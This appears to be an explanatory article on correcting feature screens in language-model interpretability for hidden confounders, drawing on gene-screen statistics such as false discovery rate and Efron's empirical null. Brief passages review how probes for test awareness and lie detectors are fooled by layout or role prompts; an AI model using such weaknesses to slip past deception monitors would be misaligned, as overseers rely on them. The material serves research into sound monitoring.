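# Correcting for hidden confounders when screening neurons and features for a behaviour

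## What is a feature screen, and what is a hidden confounder?

Interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by examining the numbers inside it. Much of this work begins with a feature screen, which tests every unit in a large set for association with one behaviour, such as writing out a chain of reasoning or refusing a request, and ranks the units by the result. Researchers then study the top-ranked units. The ranking can mislead them if the prompts that show the behaviour also differ from the other prompts in a way that nobody recorded. Biologists screening genes for association with disease faced this problem some twenty years ago, and statisticians developed methods that estimate the unrecorded differences from the measurements themselves. *Capturing Heterogeneity in Gene Expression Studies by Surrogate Variable Analysis* (Leek and Storey, 2007) introduced one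 such method, which builds stand-ins for the missing variables and adjusts each gene's score for them.

### Neurons, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer, the token has its own list of numbers, often thousands long, called activations. A neuron is a single unit of the network, and its activation is the number it outputs.

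Many neurons respond in several unrelated contexts. The usual explanation, which *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) outlines, is superposition. In superposition, the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap. A space of 4,000 dimensions has room for only 4,000 directions at right angles to one another, but it has room for vastly more that are nearly at right angles, and concepts stored along these interfere with each other only a little.

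A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that tries to undo the overlap. Its encoder turns the activations at a token into a much longer list of numbers, and its decoder rebuilds the original activations from that list as a weighted sum,

x̂ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … ,

where x is the original list of activations, x̂ the reconstruction, b a constant, dᵢ the direction that belongs to unit i and fᵢ(x) the activation of that unit. In the standard design, training penalises the error of the reconstruction and also the total size of the activations fᵢ(x). The penalty on size drives most of them to zero, so that a handful of units has to account for each token. One such unit is a feature, and the whole collection is a dictionary. From here on "feature" covers neurons too, since a screen treats both in the same way.

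Dictionaries are large because, if superposition is right, a model represents far more concepts than it has dimensions. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained three dictionaries on one layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and about 65% of the features in the largest dictionary did not activate at all over a sample of ten million tokens. The dictionaries in public use are smaller. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) lists sizes of 16,000 and 262,000 features for Gemma Scope 2, which covers Google's Gemma 3 models, and 32,000 and 128,000 for Llama Scope, which covers Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Even the smallest of these has more features than anyone will read through by hand, and Gemma Scope 2 has a separate dictionary for each layer.

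### How a screen works

A screen starts from two sets of text, one that shows the behaviour and one that does not. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran a typical screen in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* They sampled 1,000 reasoning texts from a corpus of worked answers, in one case solutions to hard mathematics problems, and 1,000 comparison texts from the Pile, a large collection of general text. They cut the inputs to 64 tokens.

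The autoencoder gives every feature a value at every token, so a 64-token text has 64 values per feature, but the screen needs only one. Ma and colleagues took the maximum, which ignores repetition, so a word that activates a feature five times counts no more than a word that does so once. An alternative is the mean over tokens, which *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) uses to allow for prompts of different lengths. A feature that fires once, at strength 8, in a 64-token text has a maximum of 8 but a mean of 0.125. Some researchers instead use the value at the last token. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) compares such rules on Gemma 3 27B and reports that only the last-token value cleanly separated the test conditions from their baselines.

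Each feature now has one number per prompt, and the researcher needs a score for how far the two sets of prompts lie apart. The simplest is the difference between the two means. It favours features that happen to run on a large scale, so many screens divide it by the spread of the values within the two sets, which gives Cohen's d:

d = (mean with the behaviour − mean without it) / pooled standard deviation.

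By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The AUC (area under the curve) uses only the order of the values. It is the probability that a randomly drawn prompt with the behaviour has a higher value than a randomly drawn prompt without it, so 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. The t-statistic divides the difference in means by its standard error, so it grows with the number of prompts. With n prompts on each side, t = d × √(n/2), so a d of 0.2 with 1,000 prompts on each side gives a t of about 4.5. The multiplier is the same for every feature, so d and t rank the features in the same order.

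The remaining steps are to rank the features and inspect the top ones. Ma and colleagues ranked the features by d, checked the result against AUC, and kept the top 100 out of 16,384 (or out of 65,536 for one model). Researchers usually inspect a feature by reading the texts on which it fires most strongly and then intervening on it. Steering adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's activations, and ablation sets the feature to zero or to some reference value. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) describe the general practice as finding features by correlations, differences in class means or feature-by-feature tests, and then using them for steering or ablation.

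### Chance hits and the false discovery rate

A screen of this size will turn up some associations by chance. The standard way to account for this is the p-value, the probability of a score at least as extreme as the observed one if the feature had no association with the behaviour. Researchers commonly count a feature as a hit when its p-value is below 5%. This rule is tolerable for one test, but with 16,384 tests and no feature related to the behaviour, it gives about 819 false hits (16,384 × 0.05).

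This is the multiple-testing problem. In a famous example from neuroscience, researchers in 2009 put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis without correction marked regions of its brain as active. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar result for a language model with random weights, which had learned nothing about film reviews. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, several patterns in the model's activations still correlated with whether the review was favourable, at p < 0.05.

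The bluntest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 16,384 features, a p-value then has to fall below about 0.000003. This limits the chance of even one false hit but discards many true ones. In *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, Benjamini and Hochberg (1995) proposed instead limiting the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of declared hits that are false. A researcher who accepts an FDR of 5% and declares 1,000 hits should expect no more than about 50 to be false.

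Their procedure takes three steps:

1. Sort the p-values of all m tests from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the i-th p-value with i × 0.05/m. For 16,384 features the smallest has to beat 0.000003, as under Bonferroni, but the 100th only has to beat 0.0003 and the 1,000th only 0.003.
3. Find the last p-value in the sorted list that lies at or below its threshold, and declare that feature and every feature before it a hit.

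Genome research took up the idea early because it faced the same kind of problem. Storey and Tibshirani (2003), in *Statistical Significance for Genome-Wide Studies*, consider data sets with thousands of variables, which they also call "features", and expect a fair number of them to be truly significant. A rule that forbids even one error is too strict for such data.

The procedure's guarantee holds when the tests are independent or positively correlated and each p-value is correct. In *Confounder Adjustment in Multiple Hypothesis Testing*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2015) identify the second condition as the one that a hidden confounder violates.

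### What a confounder is

Suppose a haulage company compares its trucks from two manufacturers and finds that make A uses less fuel than make B. The company sends most of its A trucks on motorway runs and most of its B trucks into cities. Any truck uses less fuel on motorways, so the comparison mixes the effect of the make with the effect of the route. Route is a confounder because it affects the outcome (fuel use), is correlated with the variable under study (make), and is not a consequence of that variable. The confounder is hidden if the company kept no record of routes, because it then can't compare A with B separately on motorways and in cities.

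The same thing happens with prompts. In a hypothetical screen for refusal, the model refuses 100 prompts and answers another 100. Most of the refused prompts come from one benchmark that phrases every request as "Write a tutorial on how to…", so this template occurs in 90 of the refused prompts and only 10 of the answered ones. A feature that has activation 1 wherever the template occurs and 0 elsewhere then has a mean of 0.9 on the refused prompts and 0.1 on the answered ones. That difference gives a Cohen's d of about 2.7, which would put the feature at or near the top of almost any list. But the feature has no association with refusal once the template is held fixed, because its activation is 1 on all 100 prompts with the template and 0 on the other 100, whether the model refuses or not.

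A hidden factor is any unrecorded property of the prompts that affects many features, such as topic, template or length. It becomes a confounder only when it is also correlated with the behaviour. If the template had occurred in 50 prompts on each side, it would have added noise to many features without favouring either set. That noise can still hide a true association, but it does not consistently raise the ranking of template features across screens.

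### Genes and features

A gene screen measures the expression, or activity, of thousands of genes in tissue samples from people with and without a disease, then ranks the genes by how strongly their expression correlates with the disease. Laboratories process samples in batches, and the samples in a batch share a day, a technician and reagents from the same lot. These shared conditions shift the readings of many genes. If most of the diseased samples were processed on Monday and most of the healthy ones on Tuesday, a gene that is sensitive to Monday's reagents will look like a disease gene. Hidden factors can also come from outside the laboratory. Leek and Storey use the example of age, which alters the expression of many genes. When the patients are older than the healthy subjects, an analysis that leaves out age attributes some of its effect to the disease.

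The two kinds of screen line up piece by piece.

| | Gene screen | Feature screen | Symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of observation | tissue sample | prompt | one row of Y |
| Thing tested | gene | feature | one column of Y |
| Measurement | expression level | activation, reduced to one number per prompt | an entry of Y |
| Variable of interest | disease or no disease | behaviour or no behaviour | X |
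| Typical hidden factor | laboratory batch | prompt template | Z |
| Follow-up | experiments on a few genes | steering or ablation of a few features | |

The notation follows Wang and colleagues. Y is the activation matrix, with a row for each of the n prompts and a column for each of the p features. For 2,000 prompts and 16,384 features, it has about 33 million entries. X is a column holding the behaviour label for each prompt. Z holds the hidden factors, one per column, which the researcher has not recorded. An ordinary screen computes the association between each column of Y and X without accounting for Z, so it estimates the marginal effect τ = β + Γα, where β is the direct effect and Γα is the contribution from the hidden factors.

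### Why the order matters more than the number of hits

Intervening on a feature takes far more work than scoring it. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a study of models that control robots, ranks features and evaluates only a small set of candidates because closed-loop tests are resource-intensive. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) selects the 50 top-ranked features and runs its full steering protocol on four of them. Ma and colleagues steered three features. Gene researchers face the same constraint. Because biologists select only a subset of genes for further study, Leek and Storey call the accuracy and stability of the ranking arguably the most important benefit of their method.

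The FDR is a poor guide to what such a researcher will find. Suppose 50 of a screen's 500 hits are false, an acceptable 10%. If the false hits are ranked at the bottom, a researcher who studies the top 50 will see only true hits. If they are ranked at the top, all 50 features under study are false hits, though the overall share is still 10%. Precision at k, the share of true hits among the k top-ranked features, distinguishes these cases, since precision at 50 is 1 in the first and 0 in the second.

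In a large screen, chance is seldom the reason for the second case. With 1,000 prompts on each side, a t of 4 corresponds to a d of about 0.18, and roughly one unrelated feature in 16,384 will reach it in either direction by chance. The top 100 features in the main experiments of Ma and colleagues had an average d between 0.675 and 1.043, depending on the model, the layer and the corpus. Features with effects that large are almost certainly associated with the label, but a confounder can produce that association just as well as the behaviour can. Collecting more prompts of the same kind will only make their p-values smaller.

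## What besides the behaviour have feature screens picked up?

A researcher can test what a top-ranked feature responds to by changing one property of the text and leaving the rest alone. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, January 2026 preprint; published at ICML as *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*) did this with the top 100 features of the reasoning screen described above. Inserting a few words was enough to activate many of them. Studies of harmful requests, lies, hallucination and test awareness have found similar problems, although some selections held up.

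### Reasoning features that respond to words

Worked answers contain more reasoning than general text, but they also use words such as "wait", "let" and "therefore" more often. For each top-ranked feature, Ma and colleagues listed the tokens on which it had the highest average activation in the reasoning texts. They then inserted three of these tokens into non-reasoning texts of 64 tokens, at the start, at intervals or in place of existing words. In other versions, they inserted phrases of two or three tokens, some with the words that usually come before them. These insertions do not add reasoning to the text, so a feature that tracks reasoning should hardly respond.

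They measured the response as Cohen's d between the texts with and without the insertion, and kept the largest effect among the insertion methods. A feature counted as at least weakly token-driven if d reached 0.2 and the difference was statistically significant. In the 14 main configurations of model, layer and corpus, 45% to 90% of the features met that standard. Across all 22 configurations, which add three more models and two other ranking scores, the range was 43% to 96%.

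A d of 0.2 is an easy threshold to meet, and keeping the best of several methods makes it easier still. If only large effects count (a d of 0.8 or more), the range in the main configurations falls to 23–66%. The result also depends on the model. In two models from the older Gemma 2 family, at most 8% of the features showed a large effect.

A second test covered the features that did not respond to inserted tokens, with at most 20 per configuration. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, received the tokens and texts that activated a feature most and proposed what the feature detects. It then wrote non-reasoning texts to fit that guess and paraphrased the reasoning texts, keeping the reasoning but changing the wording. A non-reasoning text counted as a counterexample if its activation was more than half of the feature's maximum on the original reasoning texts, and a paraphrase counted if its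 activation was below 5% of that maximum. The model had up to ten rounds to find three counterexamples of each kind.

None of the 248 features tested in the main configurations met the criteria for a reasoning feature, nor did any of the 117 tested in the three other models. Many responded instead to openers such as "Let's break down", or to the wording of exercises, such as "We are given".

The criteria for a reasoning feature are strict. It has to activate reliably on reasoning, stay inactive on non-reasoning text that contains the typical phrases, and keep its activation when the wording changes but the logic does not. A feature that responds partly to reasoning and partly to a phrase fails, and so would a feature for one style of reasoning. A few counterexamples from a determined search also don't show how often the feature goes wrong on ordinary text. Ma and colleagues accept that their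 results do not rule out features that respond to both reasoning and phrases, or reasoning that the model represents across many features.

They also steered three top-ranked features in Gemma 3 12B and describe the changes as minimal or slightly negative, which understates the drops they report. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% or 33.3%, depending on the feature. None of the three improved accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems either. But each intervention added twice the feature's maximum activation, and an addition that large may damage the output whatever the feature represents.

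Not every cue in this study is strictly a confounder. "We are given" comes from the mathematics problems in the corpus, and a researcher could have avoided it by choosing other problems. But a model may write "wait" as a result of changing its mind, which makes the word a consequence of the behaviour. A correction that removes everything correlated with "wait" may then remove part of the behaviour too.

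### Why a sparse dictionary may favour cues

Ma and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why features for cues are so common. They treat the activations on a reasoning text as the sum of two parts,

h = a·v₁ + b·g.

The first part is a cue, such as "wait", which always lies along the same direction v₁ with strength a. The second part, with strength b, stands for everything that varies between one piece of reasoning and the next. It is random and spreads evenly over k − 1 other directions, so that g has an expected squared length of 1 however many directions there are. The autoencoder then picks the list of feature activations z that minimises

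‖h − Wz‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where the columns of W are the k directions. The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the total size of the activations multiplied by a penalty λ.

Because the directions are at right angles, the problem splits into k separate ones with a simple solution. Every coordinate of h moves towards zero by λ/2, and any coordinate smaller than λ/2 becomes exactly zero. A cue with a above λ/2 therefore survives with strength a − λ/2. The variation fares worse, since each of its coordinates has a typical size of only b/√(k − 1), which shrinks as k grows. The theorem bounds what is left of it:

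E[z₂² + … + zₖ²] ≤ b² · √(2/π) · exp(−u²/2)/u, with u = λ√(k − 1)/(2b).

If a = b = 1 and λ = 0.5, the threshold is 0.25. The cue keeps a strength of 0.75, or 56% of its squared size. If the variation spreads over 100 directions, a typical coordinate is 0.1, and the bound lets at most 1.4% of its squared size survive. Over 400 directions, the bound is less than one part in a million. A second theorem gives a similar result for autoencoders that keep a fixed number of the largest activations instead of penalising their total size.

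Ma and colleagues present this idealised model only as motivation. It gives the autoencoder a perfect dictionary from the start, whereas a real autoencoder has to learn its directions and might learn some that capture common patterns in the variation. More importantly, the model assumes that the cue has a stable direction and the rest of reasoning has none. If the computation behind backtracking, for example, had its own direction, the penalty would preserve it as readily as it preserves "wait". The theorem therefore explains how a cue can crowd out a diffuse behaviour, but experiments are needed to establish whether reasoning is diffuse in this way.

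One experiment suggests that the training method accounts for part of the problem. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained two kinds of autoencoder on Qwen3.5-9B. The standard kind reconstructs the activations at each token, and the new kind reconstructs their average over a passage of 32 to 512 tokens. The paper then looked for features that detect backtracking when cue words are removed. The passage-level features found 66% of the cases, while the token-level ones found less than 5%. The model's activations therefore contained information about backtracking that does not depend on the cue words, but the token-level dictionaries did not isolate it. Correcting the ranking cannot fix this, because a screen can rank only the features in the dictionary.

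### Phrasing and format

Much of the other evidence comes from probes, which are simple classifiers, usually linear, that predict a label from a model's activations. A probe weighs all the activations together, while a screen scores one feature at a time. Confounders distort the results of both, because anything that predicts the label raises the score.

Probes for harmful requests have picked up the phrasing used in harmful datasets. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), Wang, Wei and colleagues trained probes that separated harmful from harmless prompts with over 98% accuracy. They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content but keep the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes classified only 8% to 37% of the new prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o rephrased these harmless prompts, accuracy on two of the datasets recovered to between 83% and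 100%. A classifier that only counts words and short phrases, with no access to the model, scored between 84% and 100% on the original task, so high accuracy on that task did not require understanding harm.

Probes for test awareness, a model's ability to tell an evaluation from ordinary use, have a similar weakness. They are usually trained to separate benchmark questions from chat messages, which also differ in layout. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained such a probe on Llama 3.1 8B. It classified 98.8% of benchmark questions and none of the chat messages as evaluation. Devbunova then had another model rewrite the chat messages in the benchmarks' layout, for example as multiple-choice questions, and the probe classified 94.5% of them as evaluation. Rewriting the messages in a formal, academic tone had almost no effect, so the probe was responding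 to layout.

Devbunova also trained a probe on data in which both classes contained both layouts, and the error on the reformatted messages fell to 7.2%. But this second probe may have learned to recognise text from ShareGPT, because all the chat messages, reformatted or not, came from that collection and none of the evaluation prompts did.

Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, checked for this kind of problem in individual features that predict wrong answers to multiple-choice questions in two Gemma 3 models. They gave each feature four scores, for how much its activation depends on the letter of the correct answer, on the prompt template, on the order of the answers, and on the topic, length or wording of the text. A feature failed if any score was above the 80th percentile. Of 711 features chosen by a method adapted from an earlier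 hallucination screen, 679 (95.5%) failed in every setting in which the method had chosen them.

The 95.5% failure rate should be compared with a baseline. The scores are percentiles, so a fifth of all features exceed the threshold on each one by construction. If the four scores were independent, 59% of features would fail at least one (1 − 0.8⁴), whatever the features represent. The chosen features were also active far more often than the comparison features, and a feature that is nearly always zero has less chance to vary with the template. The chosen features still failed well above the baseline rate, but by less than the 95.5% figure alone suggests.

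### Data source and topic

Researchers who need many examples of a behaviour often pool several datasets. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, combined 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts to train classifiers for malicious prompts. Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so any feature that identifies one of these datasets also predicts the label. A classifier identified a prompt's source dataset from its features with 96.6% accuracy.

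Fomin then measured how much each feature's weight in the malicious-prompt classifier depended on a single dataset. He removed the datasets from the training data one at a time and scored each feature by the lowest share of its original weight that it kept. A feature whose weight fell from 0.8 to 0.2 without one dataset would score 0.25. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 28% scored below 0.5 in Llama 3.1 8B and 44% in Gemma 3 27B. The 0.5 cut-off is arbitrary, and other choices give results from 14% to 56%.

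This is the closest published case to a confounded ranking of features. Most of the top 50 features were stable, and these had a larger Cohen's d than the dataset-dependent ones, so a ranking by d would have favoured them. But six of the 14 dataset-dependent features in Llama were active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts as on harmless ones, so a screen would not reveal their dependence on the dataset. Removing all 14 lowered the classifier's AUC by only 0.1 percentage points, because other features carried the same information. Removing the most confounded features from a list therefore does not remove the confounder from the remaining features.

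Topic can have a similar effect. *H-Neurons* (2025) reported that a tiny share of a model's neurons predicts when it will hallucinate (state something false or unsupported). Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, repeated the selection on five models in six domains, including law, finance and science. The chosen neurons predicted hallucination with an AUC of 0.783 in the domain used to select them, but only 0.563 in the others. This rules out reading them as general hallucination neurons. It does not prove that they tracked topic, since a model may go wrong about law and about chemistry for different reasons.

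A second re-test gave the original claim more support. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, ran the selection on Gemma 3 4B with three sets of questions. The selected neurons again predicted hallucination. Switching them off lowered accuracy on trivia questions from 49.6% to 47.2%, while switching off random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. No neuron appeared in all three selections, although the trivia and biomedical selections shared four, far more than expected by chance among 348,160 neurons. The overlap was low partly because the classifier's choice among highly correlated neurons is largely arbitrary, and 19 of 22 selected neurons had a correlation above 0.7 with some neuron outside the selection.

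### Instructions and lies

Researchers usually collect lies from a language model by telling it to lie, so the lies differ from the honest answers in their instructions as well as their truth. In a control experiment in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), probes for deception still separated honest from deceptive instructions when the response contained no claim that could be true or false.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes for truth and deception. In the main data for Llama 3.3 70B, the model gave true answers as a helpful assistant and false ones in a role, such as a flat-earther. Most probes reached an AUC between 0.86 and 0.94. But the system prompt, the instruction that sets the role, was enough to predict the label, so the researchers then placed both kinds of answer under the same role. Two probes that had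 done well fell below chance (from 0.86 to 0.44 and from 0.90 to 0.33), as did one that had been barely above it (from 0.55 to 0.33). Two others that had done well lost less than 0.02.

Another test separated truth from obedience. The prompt asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe compared "(13)", which is true but disobeys the instruction, with "[11]", which is false but obeys it. All but one of the earlier probes scored between 0.03 and 0.39, so they mostly rated the false answer as more truthful. The exception scored 0.96, but it had scored well below chance on the main data.

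Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new probe on data that included examples where the system prompt requires a wrong answer, so that obedience no longer correlated with truth. It scored 0.98 when both answers shared a role, and 1.00 on the bracket test, which its training data had prepared it for. Controlling for a known factor helped, but on another model, Gemma 4 31B, one of the older probes passed the tests for all three factors the researchers had identified (obedience, the likelihood of the answer and the beliefs of the role) and still scored only 0.17 when both answers shared a role. They conclude that there are probably more confounders to find.

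### Which factors could have been recorded?

Most of the factors in these studies were visible in the prompts or known to whoever assembled them. A recorded factor can go directly into the regression without being estimated.

| Prompt factor | How it comes to go along with the behaviour | Could it have been recorded? |
|---|---|---|
| Cue words and stock phrases | Texts with the behaviour share a vocabulary, such as "wait" or "we are given" | Partly: counting words is easy, but the researcher has to know which ones matter |
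| Template or layout | One set of prompts comes from benchmarks, the other from chats | Yes |
| Length | Prompts from one source run longer; Devbunova's benchmark questions had a median of 248 characters, the chat messages 113 before matching | Yes, exactly |
| Data source | Some datasets contain only one class | Yes, but a dataset with one class offers no comparison within it |
| Topic | The behaviour is more common in some subjects | Roughly, with subject labels or a topic classifier |
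| Letter and order of answers | The correct answer falls under some letters more often | Yes |
| Instruction or role | The researcher elicits the behaviour by asking for it | Yes for the instruction; whether an answer obeys it can take judgement |
| Likelihood of the response | The model finds true answers more probable than false ones | Yes, from the model's output probabilities |

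## Why do ordinary multiple-testing corrections leave the order wrong?

A researcher can apply the standard corrections for multiple testing even when nobody has recorded the template or the topic, but these corrections only set the cutoff for hits on the ranked list. A hidden confounder puts features in the wrong places on that list, and changing the cutoff doesn't reorder them.

### How the hidden factor enters the score

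Wang and colleagues describe the problem with two equations. With one hidden factor, the activation of feature j on prompt i is

Yᵢⱼ = Xᵢβⱼ + ZᵢΓⱼ + Eᵢⱼ.

Xᵢ is the behaviour label, here coded +1 for a prompt with the behaviour and −1 for a prompt without it, and βⱼ is the feature's direct effect. Zᵢ is the value of the hidden factor on that prompt, and the loading Γⱼ is how strongly the feature responds to it. Eᵢⱼ is noise, which the model takes to be independent from one feature to the next. The other equation links the hidden factor to the label:

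Zᵢ = αXᵢ + Wᵢ.

The confounding strength α is how far the factor shifts with the label, and Wᵢ is the part of the factor that has nothing to do with the label. Putting this expression for Zᵢ into the equation for Yᵢⱼ gives

Yᵢⱼ = Xᵢ(βⱼ + Γⱼα) + WᵢΓⱼ + Eᵢⱼ.

An ordinary screen compares Y with X alone. The last two terms are unrelated to the label and average out over many prompts, so the screen estimates the coefficient of Xᵢ, which is the marginal effect τⱼ = βⱼ + Γⱼα. With several hidden factors, each adds its own product of loading and confounding strength to τⱼ.

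The bias in a feature's score is the product of its loading on the template (Γⱼ) and the template's imbalance between the two sides (α). A feature that doesn't respond to the template (Γⱼ = 0) therefore keeps its correct score however badly the prompts are confounded, and every feature keeps its correct score if the template is equally common on both sides (α = 0). The order is wrong because loadings differ between features. If every feature had the same loading, the template would add the same amount to every marginal effect and would not change their order.

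Wang and colleagues consider β usually more meaningful than τ, but they don't claim it is causal. A causal interpretation would require the two equations to describe how the data came about.

### Five features and one hidden factor

Suppose a screen has 400 prompts, half of which show the behaviour, and a confounding strength of 0.75. This strength corresponds to a correlation of 0.6 between the hidden factor and the label. A template would have the same correlation with the label if it occurred in 80% of the prompts with the behaviour and 20% of the others.

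The z-score, like the t-statistic, divides a feature's estimated effect by its standard error. If the noise E and the leftover part W both have variance 1, the terms the screen treats as noise have total variance 1 + Γ². The standard error is then √((1 + Γ²)/400), and the expected z-score is 20τ/√(1 + Γ²).

| Feature | Direct effect β | Loading Γ | Marginal effect τ | z-score | Place on the list |
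|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 6.0 | 2 |
| B | 0.25 | −0.2 | 0.10 | 2.0 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 9.4 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0.3 | 0.225 | 4.3 | 3 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Only A and B have a direct effect, but C, which responds only to the template, leads the list. B's direct effect is almost as large as A's, yet B comes fourth, behind both template features, which are false hits. B's loading is negative, so the template lowers its activation on the same prompts where the behaviour raises it, and the two effects partly cancel.

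Now suppose the researcher collects 40,000 prompts of the same kind. The standard errors shrink by a factor of ten, so the z-scores of A to D become 60, 20, 94 and 43. B is now significant by any standard, but so are C and D. The order of the five features is unchanged, because more data reduces the noise in each estimate but doesn't reduce the bias from the confounder.

*Multiple Hypothesis Testing Adjusted for Latent Variables* (Sun, Zhang and Owen, 2012) describes this change of order as an especially worrying effect of hidden factors, because follow-up studies start from the top of the list.

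### Moving the cut-off

With five tests, the Bonferroni correction requires a p-value below 0.01. C, A and D pass easily, and B fails with a p-value of about 0.05. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient, but it compares the fourth-smallest p-value with 0.04, so B fails again. Both methods leave C, A and D as hits. Two of the three are false, although the researcher asked for a false discovery rate of 5%.

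No cut-off on this list selects A and B alone. Any cut-off low enough to admit B also admits C and D, and a very strict one leaves only C.

The limitation extends well beyond these two methods. In *Comment*, a response to work by Bradley Efron, Cai (2008) observes that virtually all procedures for controlling the false discovery rate rank the p-values and then apply a threshold, which they choose in different ways.

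Efron (2008), in *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model*, describes the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure in a way that helps explain why the 5% guarantee fails so badly here. To estimate the share of false hits beyond a cut-off, the researcher divides the number of tests that chance alone would put there by the number actually there. The same comparison works for a narrow range of scores. In a prostate cancer study of 6,033 genes, for example, 17 genes had z-scores between 3.1 and 3.3. Efron calculates that genes with no association would account for about 2.7 of them, so roughly one in six is likely to be false.

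The 2.7 comes from the theoretical null, the assumption that the z-scores of unrelated genes follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Feature C has no direct effect, but its z-score is centred on 9.4. Such a value would almost never occur under the theoretical null, so the procedure counts C as a true hit.

### Efron's empirical null

A single test has to rely on theory for its null distribution. With thousands of tests, a researcher can see whether the theory fits. Efron (2004), in *Large-Scale Simultaneous Hypothesis Testing*, proposed estimating the null from the z-scores themselves, in four steps:

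1. Draw a histogram of all the z-scores.
2. Assume that most of the scores near zero belong to unrelated genes. Efron has in mind screens where at least 90% of the genes are unrelated.
3. Fit a normal curve to the central peak, which gives a centre δ₀ and a width σ₀.
4. Judge every z-score against this curve, the empirical null, instead of the theoretical one.

The choice between the theoretical and empirical null can decide the outcome of a study. Efron's 2008 paper applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, at a false discovery rate of 10%, to two sets of gene data. The first compares seven breast-cancer patients with a BRCA1 mutation to eight with a BRCA2 mutation. Its central peak is wider than theory predicts, and switching to the empirical null reduces the number of hits from 107 to none. The second compares four men with HIV to four without. Its central peak is narrower than theory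 predicts, with a width of about 0.75, and the switch raises the number of hits from 22 to 180.

Efron gives hidden factors as one reason a peak can be too wide. In a simple example from his 2004 paper, an unrecorded variable creates a small difference between the two groups in every gene, with a random size and sign. If these differences are about as large as the ordinary sampling error, the z-scores spread out √2 times as widely as theory predicts.

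A permutation test can't detect the problem. The researcher shuffles the labels many times and recalculates the scores to see what they look like when the label means nothing. But shuffling also removes the labels' correlation with the hidden factor, so the shuffled scores have nearly the theoretical width and the real scores look large by comparison.

Efron adds that the same data allow two readings. The differences are part of the signal if they would recur with the same signs in a repeat of the study, but if they would recur at random, they are noise and the empirical null is the right standard. Prompts don't clearly belong to either case, because a template effect will replicate as long as researchers draw their refused prompts from the same benchmark and may vanish when they change benchmarks.

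The empirical null can thus correct an inflated count of hits, but it barely changes the ranking. *Conformalized Multiple Testing under Unknown Null Distribution with Symmetric Errors* (2025) summarises Efron's adjustment as a shifted mean and an altered variance. In effect, each z-score becomes (z − δ₀)/σ₀, with the same two numbers for every feature. Suppose the five features belong to a large screen whose central peak is centred at 0 with a width of 2. The adjusted scores of A to D are then 3.0, 1.0, 4.7 and 2.2. A cut-off of 4 on the new scale would discard A and keep C. Sun and colleagues write that the method adjusts significance levels but does not alter the ordering.

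An exception is ranking by absolute score, where a feature with a positive score and one with a negative score can change places if δ₀ is not zero. With a centre of 0.5 and a width of 1, for example, scores of 3.0 and −2.8 become 2.5 and −3.3. The order can also change when features are ranked by local false discovery rate, which *Size, power and false discovery rates* (Efron, 2007) defines as the probability that a gene is unrelated given its z-score. Cai shows that this ranking can put a less extreme score ahead of a more extreme one, typically when the true effects are lopsided.

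These corrections don't help with a confounder because they give features with the same z-score the same result. In the example, a feature with no direct effect and a loading of 0.44 would have a z-score of about 6.0, as A does, so z-scores alone can't distinguish the two.

### Dependent tests and confounded tests

Much of the literature on multiple testing deals with correlated tests, but these methods do not necessarily correct for hidden factors. A hidden factor makes tests correlated even when it is not a confounder. Suppose the template is unrelated to the label, so that α = 0. In any sample of 400 prompts, the template will still be slightly more common with one label than the other by chance, and this will push the scores of all the template features up or down together.

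The equations separate this chance imbalance from confounding. The estimated effect of a feature is

βⱼ + Γⱼ(α + w) + noise,

where w is the chance imbalance in the sample. Its typical size is 1/√n, which is 0.05 for 400 prompts and 0.005 for 40,000. It also has a different value, and often a different sign, in each new sample. In the example, α stays at 0.75 throughout.

Dependence alone therefore makes the share of false hits vary from study to study, but does not consistently raise or lower it. Efron simulated this in the 2008 paper with 3,000 z-scores, of which 2,700 came from null tests as correlated as the breast-cancer genes. He ran the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure 1,000 times with a target of 10% false hits. On average, 9.1% of the hits were false, close to the target, but the share in a single run depended strongly on the width of the central peak in that run's z-scores.

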